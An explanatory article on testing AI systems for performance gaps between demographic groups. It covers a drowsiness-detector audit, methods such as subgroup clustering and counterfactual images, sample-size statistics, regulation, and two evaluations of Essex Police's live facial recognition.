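Since July 2024, new vehicles sold in the European Union have had to warn drivers who seem drowsy or inattentive. Many systems monitor steering, but a growing number use a camera to look for closed eyes, yawns and nodding.

*Who does drowsiness detection protect?* (2026), from the EU-funded ethical AI project ALFIE, reports an audit of camera-based drowsiness detection models by Catalink, a company in the project. Catalink tested five public models and one of its own on about 2,000 images from three driving datasets. Half the images showed drowsy drivers. It ran each model once on the full picture and once on the face alone, giving 12 sets of results. Five people labelled each driver's apparent ethnicity and gender, and noted glasses and facial hair.

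The audit measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of drowsy drivers that a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. In all 12 sets of results, the highest and lowest scores among ethnic groups were 27 to 42 points apart on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores were most often lowest for African and Middle Eastern drivers. The Middle Eastern group was one of the largest in the test, so a small sample doesn't explain its results.

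Other gaps were smaller. The models did better for men than for women in 7 of the 12 sets and worse for people with glasses in 9, counting only statistically significant differences. One model missed 31% of drowsy women but 15% of drowsy men, a difference that could not be seen in its overall accuracy.

The models also scored higher on bearded drivers in 9 of the 12 sets, although a beard doesn't make tiredness easier to see. Catalink suspects a shortcut in the training data. Another possible explanation is that the F1 score depends on the share of drivers in a group who are drowsy. A model that catches 80% of drowsy drivers and wrongly flags 20% of alert ones scores 80 in a group where half the drivers are drowsy, but only 62 where a fifth are. If a larger share of the bearded drivers were drowsy, the models would score higher on them even with the same error rates. The same effect could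 account for part of the gap between ethnic groups, so it is safer to compare miss rates and false alarm rates.

Catalink also found that ranking the models by an average fairness score was misleading. The two models ranked fairest were close to guessing at random, which produces no gap between groups but is useless in a safety device.

This audit was not a controlled test, because different people appear in the pictures, and it did not produce field data, because nobody was relying on the models in a moving car. If one ethnic group appeared mainly in one dataset, that dataset's camera or lighting could explain some of the group's results. *Driver Drowsiness Detection on the Edge* (Lamprou, Christodoulou and Avgerinakis, 2026), an earlier comparison by the same team, shows how much the dataset can matter. It measured the accuracy of four models on three collections of images.

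| Model | Driver Drowsiness Dataset | Yawning dataset | Team's own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 100% | 55% | 69% |
| MobileViT | 100% | 65% | 73% |
| DozeGuard | 90% | 60% | 58% |
| mini-Xception | 68% | 52% | 91% |

YOLO's accuracy varied by 45 points, more than the F1 score varied between ethnic groups in the audit, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. Part of the drop may come from the task, since the second dataset is labelled for yawning, and a tired driver may not be yawning. Image preparation also affected accuracy. MobileViT's rose from 65% to 96% when the team cropped the yawning images to the face and adjusted the contrast.

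The Driver Drowsiness Dataset has about 41,000 images but only a few dozen drivers, so a performance gap between ethnic groups could reflect the faces of two or three individuals. Photographing many more drivers would reduce this risk. A tester could also isolate the effect of glasses by photographing each driver with and without them.

Grzelak and Brandao, who audited an earlier drowsiness detector by gender and ethnicity, note that insurers and employers are also interested in this technology. The more harmful error depends on how the detector is used. In a car, the main danger is missing a drowsy driver, while at work a false alarm could count against someone who was awake.

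Test results from a powerful computer may also not predict how well the version in a vehicle works. When Lamprou and colleagues converted their models to a format for small devices, the accuracy of YOLO and mini-Xception fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. They attribute the drop to operations that the new format didn't support and to rounding the models' numbers to save space. Any audit of the original models would have missed this failure, which affected every group of drivers.

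## Which groups and conditions should a test cover?

A test should cover the people a system could harm and the conditions in which it will run. These groups and conditions combine in too many ways to test them all, so testers have to decide which combinations matter most, then look for poor performance in groups they didn't think to list.

### Starting from the intended use

Suppose a shop wants to use face recognition to spot people it has banned. A camera at the door photographs everyone who comes in, and the software searches for each face in a database of 500 banned people. A false positive could get an innocent customer thrown out, and a false negative could put staff in danger. Almost everyone who comes in will not be in the database, so the test needs many people who aren't in it as well as some who are.

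Next, the shop should list the groups who visit it. ISO/IEC's standard on biometric systems discusses sex, age, weight, height, skin lightness, ethnicity, gender and language. It also mentions other things that can affect results, including make-up, glasses, masks, drunkenness, cataracts, strokes and disabilities. The shop should include wheelchair users, because a camera at head height will film them from above. It can leave out language, because the software uses only photographs. Its list of conditions might include low sun through the door, evening lighting, a second model of camera and a larger database.

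Tests of medical AI should cover differences in the disease as well as in the patient. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, includes the severity and subtype of the disease and the patient's other illnesses alongside sex, age, race, ethnicity, height and weight. It also lists conditions such as the scanner, the imaging settings, and whether the patient was resting, standing or in intensive care. A tester who applied this list to Lunit's breast-screening model would have checked in-situ and invasive cancers separately and found the model's largest weakness.

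ISO/IEC requires testers to write a plan before they begin. The plan must specify the groups, the measures of performance, the size of gap the tester wants to be able to detect, and which conditions will vary and which will stay the same. Writing the plan first makes it harder for a company to pick its groups after seeing which ones make the product look good.

### Crossing groups with conditions

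A test should cover each group under each condition. If the shop tested mostly older people in the morning and mostly younger people in the evening, it could not tell whether a performance gap came from age or from the lighting.

Comparing groups by one trait at a time can also miss differences between combinations of traits. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) studied a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied significantly between combinations of age and race, but this pattern did not appear when they compared ages and races separately.

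The table shows what happens if the shop takes 12,000 test photographs and spreads them evenly over a growing number of combinations, or cells.

| Factor added | Categories | Cells so far | Photographs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 2 | 6,000 |
| Age band | 4 | 8 | 1,500 |
| Ethnicity | 5 | 40 | 300 |
| Camera | 3 | 120 | 100 |
| Lighting | 4 | 480 | 25 |
| Head angle | 2 | 960 | 12.5 |

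Twelve photographs are far too few to measure an error rate of a few per cent. Real visitors would also be spread unevenly across the cells. An ethnic group that supplied 2% of the photographs would have only 240 for its 192 cells.

Conditions are easier to add than groups, because testers can photograph the same person under every condition. With three cameras, four kinds of light and two angles, each person supplies 24 photographs, so 500 people supply 12,000. Using the same faces in every condition also makes comparisons between conditions more precise. But 500 people spread evenly over 40 demographic groups is still only 12 or 13 people per group, however many photographs each one supplies. Doctors have less freedom to reuse people across conditions, because they can't X-ray a patient repeatedly just to test software.

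A tester can make the grid manageable by studying two factors at a time. Every photograph then counts towards all 15 pairs of factors, and even the largest pairs, such as age and ethnicity, have only 20 cells with 600 photographs each. A failure that affects only older Black women in dim light would be diluted in every pair, so the tester should add a few combinations of three or more factors where there is reason to expect trouble, such as dark skin, dim light and a cheap camera.

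Testers should put their remaining effort where the likely harm is greatest. A small group that faces serious consequences may need more test photographs than its share of visitors would suggest, while cells that can't occur in the shop need none. Testers should also disclose which cells they left empty. ISO/IEC requires them to report any difference between the test conditions and those in which the system will run.

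### Keeping some sites and devices unseen

A model can do well in a test because the test contains the same shortcuts as the training data. In an example from the FDA, photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, include a ruler. A model that had learned to look for the ruler would also do well on test photographs from the same clinic. The FDA's draft guidance therefore recommends that test data generally come from sites that played no part in development, and that developers have no access to the data.

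It adds that one site is generally not enough, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites or health systems may be appropriate. Testing at three sites can still miss a problem. If a model failed at one hospital in five, a test at three hospitals picked at random would miss the failure 51% of the time (0.8³). A test at ten would miss it 11% of the time.

The unseen sites also need a mix of groups, so that testers can separate the effect of a site from the effect of its patients. A manufacturer that expects customers to use several scanners or cameras should also keep at least one device model out of the training data and use it for testing.

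### How population change became a benchmark

Researchers once tested most models on data from the same source as the training data, or on artificially altered images. Two sets of public tests from 2020 and 2021 helped make it routine to test models on changes in the population itself.

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) started from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into narrow classes such as breeds of dog. It grouped these classes into broader categories, then randomly divided each category's classes between training and testing. For example, a model might learn to recognise dogs from photographs of poodles and terriers, then have to classify Dalmatians as dogs. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases.

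The team checked whether the task was still reasonable by asking people to sort the new images. These people had seen only examples from the training classes and weren't told the categories' names. They did almost as well on new classes as on familiar ones. But their task was easier than the models', because they chose between two categories at a time and the models chose among 13 to 30.

WILDS has ten datasets that capture real changes of setting. Each example is labelled with its source, such as a hospital, a wildlife camera or the author of a product review. Koh and colleagues describe the data as a mixture of these sources, and a distribution shift as a change in the share each source contributes. In the tumour dataset, the test hospital contributes no training data, so the model has to work in a new hospital. In a dataset of 448,000 online comments, by contrast, the same demographic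 groups appear in training and testing.

WILDS can't show how often a change of setting lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues left out datasets in which performance did not fall appreciably. The excluded datasets included data on police searches for weapons, compared across races and places, and on object recognition by self-driving cars in different locations. Leaving them out makes sense for comparing remedies, but it exaggerates the risk.

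Both benchmarks also cover only differences that somebody had already labelled. A good score on either is weak evidence of how a system will perform with a particular shop's camera or hospital's scanner, so the system needs to be tested on each.

### Clustering cases to find hidden groups

Even a carefully chosen list of groups can miss the people a system serves worst. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out that training a model to protect the listed groups does not directly control its errors in other groups.

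Subgroup discovery sorts test cases into clusters by their features and measures performance in each cluster. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, a paper for the MICCAI 2025 conference on medical imaging, used it on models that detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and malignant skin lesions in photographs. The method has four steps:

1. CLIP, a general-purpose image model, converts each image into a list of numbers that describe its visual features.
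2. The tester adds the prediction of the medical model under test.
3. A statistical program sorts the images into 15 clusters with similar features and predictions.
4. The tester compares the predictions with the correct diagnoses in each cluster.

The clustering doesn't use diagnoses or patients' recorded traits, so a hospital could sort new patients into clusters straight away. It would still need their diagnoses to measure accuracy.

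The team first tested the method on a problem it had created. It added two kinds of marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common among training images with enlarged hearts. It then treated the lines as a recorded trait and the tag as unknown. Comparing images with and without lines missed most of the gap in accuracy, but the clusters revealed it.

On the unaltered X-rays, the method consistently found clusters on which the model's accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% on most clusters. Accuracy wasn't that low for any group defined by one of the 20 recorded traits, which included age, sex and other illnesses. The clusters didn't correspond to patients' sex, age or ethnicity, so a doctor would have to examine the images to work out what the patients in each cluster had in common. If nobody can, the hospital will know that a problem exists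 but not whom to warn.

In the most extreme cluster, the model classified only 5% of the 738 skin lesions correctly. Just 17 were malignant, so at least 680 of the 721 benign lesions must have been false alarms. But the clustering uses the model's predictions, and the team weighted them heavily for this dataset. If a cluster contained only lesions that the model had flagged, its accuracy would equal the share that were malignant, which is 17/738, or 2%. So the result may mainly show that most of the model's alarms are false, rather than that it fails on one type of lesion. The X-ray clusters could have a milder form of the same problem.

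### Measuring the worst-off part of the population

In worst-case subpopulation testing, the tester chooses a minimum size, such as 20% of the population, and calculates how badly the model could do on any part of the population at least that large. The tester doesn't have to define any groups.

The tester first picks the traits that matter, such as age, race and income. Let μ be the expected loss for a person with given traits, for example their chance of receiving a wrong answer. If α is the minimum share, the worst-case loss is the average of μ over the share α of people with the highest values. Li and colleagues calculate it with this formula:

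W(α) = the minimum, over all values of η, of η + (1/α) × the average of max(μ − η, 0)

Suppose five people have error rates of 5%, 10%, 10%, 25% and 50%, which average 20%.

| Minimum share (α) | Worst-off people | Worst-case error rate, W(α) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | All five | 20% |
| 60% | The three with 10%, 25% and 50% | 28.3% |
| 40% | The two with 25% and 50% | 37.5% |
| 20% | The one with 50% | 50% |

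For a share of 40%, the formula reaches its minimum when η is 25%. Only one person's rate is higher, by 25 percentage points, which averages 5 points over all five people. Dividing 5 by 0.4 gives 12.5 points, and adding η gives 37.5%.

The tester can also choose the highest acceptable error rate first, then find the smallest share of the population for which every part at least that large meets the limit. If each of the five people stands for a fifth of a large population and the limit is 30%, that share is 55%. Li and colleagues call this share a certificate of robustness, and a smaller one is better. For the warfarin model, they suggest setting the minimum share at 5%, the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

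μ is hard to estimate because a tester sees only whether each answer was right or wrong. Treating the people the model got wrong as a subpopulation would be useless, because that group's error rate would be 100% even if the model made mistakes on just 20% of people overall. Li and colleagues therefore use some of the test data to train a second model that predicts the loss from people's traits. They then calculate the worst case on the rest of the data and correct for the second model's errors.

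The result still depends on which traits the tester includes. If income affects errors but isn't in the data, the calculation can't identify a group defined by income. The worst-off 5% may also be scattered across many combinations of traits, in which case the figure shows that there is a problem but gives little indication of what to fix.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a system's performance falls below a required standard for any subgroup above a minimum size. Its method lets an auditor choose new cases as results come in, and doesn't require identifying the worst subgroup or measuring the system's accuracy on it.

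### Changing a patient's age or sex in an image

A tester can change the name on a résumé but can't photograph the same patient as both a man and a woman, so counterfactual image tests use a generator to produce the missing picture. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Counterfactual Marginalisation* to test models that look for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Their generator treats each X-ray as the product of the patient's sex, age, race, lung size, disease and individual anatomy. It estimates the anatomy from the real image, changes the sex or age, and redraws the image with everything else fixed.

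The team made 16 versions of each X-ray, covering both sexes at eight ages from 20 to 90. They calculated the flip rate, which is the share of versions that receive a different decision from the original. If a model flags a patient's original X-ray but not four of the 16 versions, that patient's flip rate is 25%.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the method could detect bias by deliberately building biased models. For the most sex-biased one, they randomly deleted 95% of the training images of men with the disease and of women without it, so that being female strongly predicted disease in the remaining data. Average loss on 5,180 real X-rays did not reveal the bias, because it was almost the same as an ordinary model's (0.443 against 0.444). On the generated versions, the biased model's loss was clearly higher (0.699 against 0.594).

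The flip rates were less clear. When the team tested the models on X-rays from another collection, the flip rate was 14.3% for the ordinary model, 15.8% for the most sex-biased model and 17.4% for the most age-biased one. Either the ordinary model already depended heavily on age and sex, or the generator caused many of the flips.

A generator can make a model appear more or less biased than it is. If it blurs signs of disease when it makes a patient look older, the medical model may rightly change its answer and still appear biased. If it fails to redraw a detail that the model uses as a shortcut, such as breast tissue on a chest X-ray, the model may appear fair when it isn't. A generator trained on few old patients will probably draw them badly, which makes the test least reliable for the groups that most need it. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend checking the generator and also testing the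 model on real patients from elsewhere. The FDA wants manufacturers that submit artificial data to explain how they made it and why it suits the purpose.

Measuring flip rates doesn't require knowing each patient's correct diagnosis, so a hospital could use them as an early warning while it waits for the diagnoses it needs to measure accuracy.

### What the official texts require

ISO/IEC's standard is voluntary, and it leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable. A supplier can therefore follow it fully and still report a very large gap. The standard doesn't apply to software that estimates a person's age, gender or emotions. ISO published it in October 2024 and already lists it as due for revision.

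The FDA's draft guidance recommends reporting performance by subgroup for relevant traits of patients, equipment and sites. Manufacturers that lack information about a trait should explain why and justify using the data without it. Those that test on foreign patients should compare them with American patients and medical practice. The guidance is not binding and was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, while final guidance on pulse oximeters is a second-tier priority.

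The European Union's AI Act will impose legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring tools. As adopted in 2024, Article 10 requires their developers to use data that suit the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will run. They must also look for and correct biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights. Article 15 requires the systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lives.

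These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products, according to the leasing trade body Leaseurope. The law firm Cuatrecasas says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles.

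### Missing labels and the cost to privacy

Most tests require data on which group each person belongs to, and those data are often missing or wrong. Labeling errors usually make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a system misses 5% of cases among 9,000 people in group A and 15% among 1,000 people in group B, and the records assign a random tenth of each group to the other group. The people recorded as group B will then be 900 members of group B and 900 of group A, with a combined miss rate of 10%. The miss rate for those recorded as group A will be 5.1%, so the measured gap will be 4.9 percentage points instead of 10.

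The ISO/IEC standard recommends against guessing a person's group from the photograph under test, because a distorting lens could change both the guess and the recognition score, and so produce a false link between them. Catalink's audit of drowsiness detectors relied on this kind of guess. The standard's preferred method is to record people's groups when taking the photographs, and it requires testers to establish sex by asking people or analysing their DNA.

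Ethnic categories are also hard to compare between tests. The British police tests used three ethnic groups, while NIST often uses region of birth. For a camera, skin lightness may be more useful than either, and a tester can measure it with an instrument. Skin lightness can't replace ethnicity altogether, because faces differ in other ways and discrimination law protects people by race.

Collecting better labels means holding sensitive information about people's race, health or disabilities, which could harm them if it leaked or if someone used it for another purpose. Crossing the traits increases the risk, because a cell in the shop's grid that contains only one person could identify that person even without a name.

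EU law restricts such data but makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. The exception originally covered only developers of high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus extends it to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI. They can use it only when strictly necessary to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the law firm Steptoe. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for narrow limits and strong safeguards when they reviewed the proposal in January 2026, the National Law Review reports.

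A company can reduce the intrusion by recruiting volunteers for the test instead of collecting sensitive data from every user. The National Physical Laboratory tested face recognition with 401 recruits. Volunteers can describe themselves and agree to how testers will use the information, but they may be younger, healthier or more cooperative than the people who will encounter the system in daily life. Clustering needs no demographic labels, so testers can apply it to data from ordinary use to supplement a volunteer test, but it can't confirm that a system works equally well for a particular ethnic group.

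## How many people does a test need, and how should its results be read?

A tester needs about 680 people in each group to reliably detect that a system recognises 90% of one group but only 85% of another. The tester needs about 23,500 in each group to distinguish a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. Few tests have that many people in every subgroup, so "no significant difference" often means only that the test was too small to detect a difference. This helps explain why two tests of the same police face recognition system appeared to contradict each other.

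### The sample-size formula

A tester who compares two groups can make two mistakes. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when the groups' true rates are equal, and testers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and 80% is a common target. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about:

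n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 90% and 85%, the square bracket is 0.09 + 0.1275, or 0.2175, and the squared gap is 0.0025. That gives 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or 683 people.

| True rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 200 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,840 |
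| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap multiplies the number of people needed by three or four. Tests for rare errors need large groups because the evidence comes from the errors that occur. Even 23,500 people would produce only about 24 false positives at a rate of 0.1%.

When a tester compares true positive rates, only real cases count towards the sample size. At the Emory hospitals, about 8 breast-screening exams in 1,000 showed cancer, so finding 680 cancers in one group would take about 83,000 exams. The Emory study had more than 600 cancers in each group and was still slightly too small. If the Lunit model's true sensitivity were 71% in Black women and 77% in White women, a study of that size would find a significant difference only about 69% of the time.

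### Confidence intervals

Testers calculate a 95% confidence interval with a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95 tests out of 100. For a rate p measured on n people, the usual interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The square root term is the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result from the true rate.

The Lunit model caught 69% of 61 cancers in Asian women. The standard error is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 61), or 5.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 57% to 81%. The model may work as well for Asian women as for White women, or it may miss nearly twice as large a share of their cancers. Testing more White women would hardly help, because almost all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the small number of Asian women with cancer.

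When comparing two groups, it's better to calculate an interval for the difference between them. Readers often check whether the groups' separate intervals overlap instead, which can mislead them. The intervals for Black women (67% to 74%) and White women (73% to 80%) overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 11 points, which excludes zero.

The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large as the measured one if the true rates were equal. Testers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A significant difference can be too small to matter. With a million people in each group, the difference between measured rates of 90.0% and 90.1% would be significant, but hardly anyone would notice it in use.

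### Two tests of one police system

Essex Police, in England, began using live face recognition regularly in August 2024. Cameras film people in the street, and Corsight's software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The force has set the threshold for alerting officers at 55 in every deployment. Watchlists hold about 2,000 people on average, according to the force's review of the system, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026).

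The force commissioned two independent tests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used recorded video from the summer of 2022, in which the 401 people who also took part in the Cognitec test walked through real crowds. The watchlist contained their photographs and about 180,000 others. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge ran the other test, in which 188 actors walked past cameras that police were using in Chelmsford.

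The Cambridge figures in the table come from Jennings, from Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* and from the extracts in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*.

| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Recorded video, four days in London and one in Cardiff | Live cameras in Chelmsford |
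| When people walked past | July and August 2022 | February 2025 |
| Participants | 401 | 188 |
| Observations | 3,988 | 2,251 |
| TPIR at threshold 55 | 89% | 50.7% |
| Black participants compared with White | 3 points higher, not significant | About 10 points higher, significant |

Both teams found that the software recognised Black participants more often, which is unusual for face recognition. Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender who walks past the cameras is therefore more likely to be identified if they are Black (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*).

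### Seven false alerts from three people

To measure false alerts, the laboratory removed the participants' photographs from the watchlist and ran the video again. At a threshold of 55, the software gave seven false alerts in 3,988 walks, an FPIR of 0.17%. They came from one Asian man, one Black man and one Black woman. The laboratory found no significant difference between groups and classed the software as equitable at this threshold.

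Seven alerts from three people can't show that the groups have equal rates. The laboratory's averages imply that the Black woman set off five of the seven. The 60 Black women in the test each walked past about ten times, and their average FPIR was 0.83%, or five alerts in 600 walks.

How alarming those five alerts look depends on whether a tester counts walks or people. The 168 White participants made about 1,680 walks and set off no alerts. If every walk had been independent and equally likely to set off an alert, the chance that all five would fall to Black women would be (600/2,280)⁵, or about 0.1%. But a woman who resembles someone on the watchlist will still resemble them on her next walk. Counted by person, one Black woman and no White participants had false alerts, and the chance that the one person affected would be a Black woman is 60/228, or 26%.

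The laboratory avoided this mistake by calculating a rate for each person before comparing groups. The overall rate of correct identifications (TPIR) had a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. It would have been 0.5 points if all 3,988 walks had been independent. For estimating this rate, the walks therefore provided about as much information as one walk each by 1,200 different people. Asking the same volunteers to walk past another ten times would have added little.

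The true rate of false alerts among White people could be above zero even though the test found none among its White participants. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With no false alerts among 168 people, the share of White people who would set one off could still be as high as 3/168, or 1.8%. Among the Black women, one in 60 set one off, or 1.7%. The test therefore can't show whether the two groups' rates differ at this threshold.

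Lower thresholds produced more false alerts and a clearer pattern.

| Threshold | False alerts | People with a false alert | FPIR: Black women | FPIR: Black men | FPIR: Asian participants | FPIR: White participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 5.02% | 1.76% | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 2.67% | 0.59% | 0.20% | 0% |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.83% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

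The laboratory found significant differences at thresholds of 50 and below. Black women had the highest rate at every threshold in the table, so the difference probably persists at 55, but there are too few alerts at that threshold to measure it.

A better argument for the threshold of 55 is that false alerts are rare for everybody. College of Policing guidance suggests an FPIR below 1 in 1,000. False positives rise roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist, so the laboratory divides its rates by 100 to estimate the rates for a list of 1,800. For Black women, that gives about 1 in 12,000. The estimate rests on one woman, but the true rate could be several times higher and still meet the guideline. On a list of 18,000, the rate would be about 1 in 1,200, which leaves almost no margin for error.

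### The gap between Black men and White men

The laboratory had many more correct identifications than false alerts to analyse. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised Black men 94.3% of the time (standard error 1.4 points) and White men 86.5% of the time (2.1 points), the highest and lowest rates of the six ethnic and gender groups. When the laboratory tested all six groups together, it got a p-value of 0.15 and concluded that the differences were not significant.

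The laboratory didn't report a separate test of Black men against White men, but its figures are enough for a rough one. The difference is 7.8 points, with a standard error of √(1.4² + 2.1²), or 2.5 points. A gap of three standard errors has a p-value of a little over 0.002, which would normally be strong evidence.

That calculation overstates the evidence for a real difference, because the pair with the largest gap was chosen after the results were seen. Six groups form 15 pairs, and the largest of 15 gaps will often be large by chance. If a tester made 15 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences existed, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The chance is lower here because the pairs share groups, but it's still well above 5%.

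The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of possible comparisons. Multiplying by 15 gives roughly 0.035, which is still below 0.05. The correction makes real differences harder to detect, so testers who plan to use it need more people. Detecting a gap between 90% and 85% after correcting for 15 comparisons would take about 1,240 people in each group instead of 680.

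The corrected p-value for the extreme pair still differs from the laboratory's 0.15, mainly because only the laboratory's test assumes that individual results vary equally in every group. That test is an analysis of variance across all six groups. The published standard errors imply that results varied about half as much among Black men as among White men, partly because a group with a rate near 100% has little room to vary. Using one average spread for everybody raises the corrected p-value for the extreme pair to about 0.2. A version of the six-group test that allows unequal spreads gives a p-value of about 0.02.

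The laboratory's data contain moderate evidence of a difference, but whether the difference is statistically significant depends on which test is used. The laboratory did not correct for multiple comparisons, which it described as beyond the scope of its report. Its method for comparing two groups allowed the groups to have unequal spreads, but its method for comparing three or more did not.

A p-value above 0.05 also doesn't show how large the gap could be. Across both sexes, the software recognised 90.8% of Black participants and 87.6% of White participants. The interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in favour of White participants to 7 points in favour of Black participants. If the police considered a gap of 5 points unacceptable, this result would not show whether the software's gap was acceptable.

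To show that a gap is small, a tester should choose the largest acceptable gap beforehand and require the whole confidence interval to lie within it. If participants varied as much as the laboratory's did and there were no true difference between groups, a test would need about 270 people in each group, each walking past ten times, for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point gap. The laboratory had 111 Black and 168 White participants. Under the laboratory's rule, software passes if the differences are not statistically significant, so a smaller test would have made a pass more likely.

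### Some days were better than others

The software's TPIR varied slightly more between days than between the six groups.

| Day | Place | Participants | TPIR at threshold 55 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Oxford Street, London | 71 | 84.2% | 2.1 points |
| 14 July | Oxford Street, London | 60 | 91.0% | 2.3 points |
| 16 July | Oxford Street, London | 89 | 85.4% | 2.3 points |
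| 28 July | Piccadilly Circus, London | 136 | 93.3% | 1.3 points |
| 13 August | Queen Street, Cardiff | 45 | 91.2% | 2.2 points |

The differences between days were significant (p = 0.001). The choice of street can't explain all of them, because results on Oxford Street alone ranged from 84% to 91%. All five days were bright and sunny, so the weather varied little. The position of the sun, the density of the crowd and the number of people in hats or sunglasses could all have contributed.

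The daily attendance figures add up to 401, so each person took part on only one day. More Black participants came on 28 July, the day with the best results, than on any other day. The National Physical Laboratory says this contributed to the demographic differences. Some of the advantage for Black men may therefore be due to the conditions at Piccadilly Circus that day.

Differences in which days the men attended are unlikely to explain the whole 7.8-point gap between Black and White men. The average TPIR on the other four days was about 87%, 6 points lower than on 28 July. If half of the Black men but only a quarter of the White men attended on 28 July, that difference would produce a gap of 0.25 × 6, or 1.5 points. Attendance could explain the whole gap only if nearly all the Black men had come on the best day and nearly all the White men on the two worst.

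The reverse is also possible. If the software does recognise Black people more easily, their attendance would have improved the figures for 28 July. Comparing groups within each day would separate the two effects, though it would leave only about 20 people per group even on the busiest day.

### Can both tests be right?

The two tests differ most in how many people the software recognised. Conditions are a more likely explanation than watchlist length, because the laboratory's watchlist was far longer than those Essex uses, and a longer list would tend to lower the TPIR, not raise it. The laboratory's participants walked in summer sunshine, and their watchlist photographs, taken the same day, showed them without glasses. The actors in Chelmsford walked past in February. The cameras and their settings may also have differed.

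The same underlying advantage can look larger in harder conditions. Suppose that scores for correct matches follow a bell-shaped curve in each group, and that the software in Chelmsford recognised 48% of White participants and 58% of Black participants, a gap of 10 points. The Black participants' curve would then be a quarter of a standard deviation higher. If conditions were good enough for the software to recognise 87.6% of White participants, as in the laboratory's test, the same shift would mean that it recognised 92.0% of Black participants, a gap of 4.4 points.

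The laboratory measured a gap of 3.2 points, with an interval that includes both 4.4 and zero. The two results are therefore compatible, even though only one was significant. The Cambridge result makes the laboratory's gap less likely to be due to chance, because a separate group of people showed a difference in the same direction.

The Cambridge result also has weaknesses. The 188 actors made about 12 walks each, so the 536 observations of Black participants probably came from about 45 people. Treating those observations as independent would give a standard error of about 2 points for Black participants' TPIR. If each actor's results were as similar from walk to walk as in the laboratory's test, the correct figure would be about 4 points. A ten-point gap would be strong evidence with a standard error of 2 points but borderline with one of 4.

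Repeated observations of the same person also make the false alerts harder to interpret. The extracts in Briefly's digest show that four of the six false identifications involved Black participants, who made up 23.8% of the observations. If all six were independent, four or more would involve Black participants by chance about 3% of the time. Bland and Verrey thought chance alone was unlikely to explain the imbalance, but they called it suggestive rather than conclusive. That caution is sensible because one person could have set off several of the alerts.

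*Live Facial Recognition*, Essex Police's summary of both tests, is less cautious and states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. It would be more accurate to say that neither study had enough false alerts at the threshold in use to settle the question.

### The pause and the return to use

The force stopped using the system on 26 August 2025. Jennings links the pause to three false alerts in the previous nine days, while the force, in its later summary, attributes it to the Cambridge findings. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Experts had already complained that an earlier bias assessment relied on tests of different software, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

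One of the August alerts shows that errors can occur in live use at scores where a test found none. The laboratory saw no false alerts with a score above 61, but on 26 August the live system wrongly matched a passer-by to a missing child with a score of 75.46. The child's photograph was a side view, unlike the custody photographs that the laboratory used, and the live system had scanned far more faces than the laboratory had. Raising the threshold within the range the laboratory considered would not have prevented this alert.

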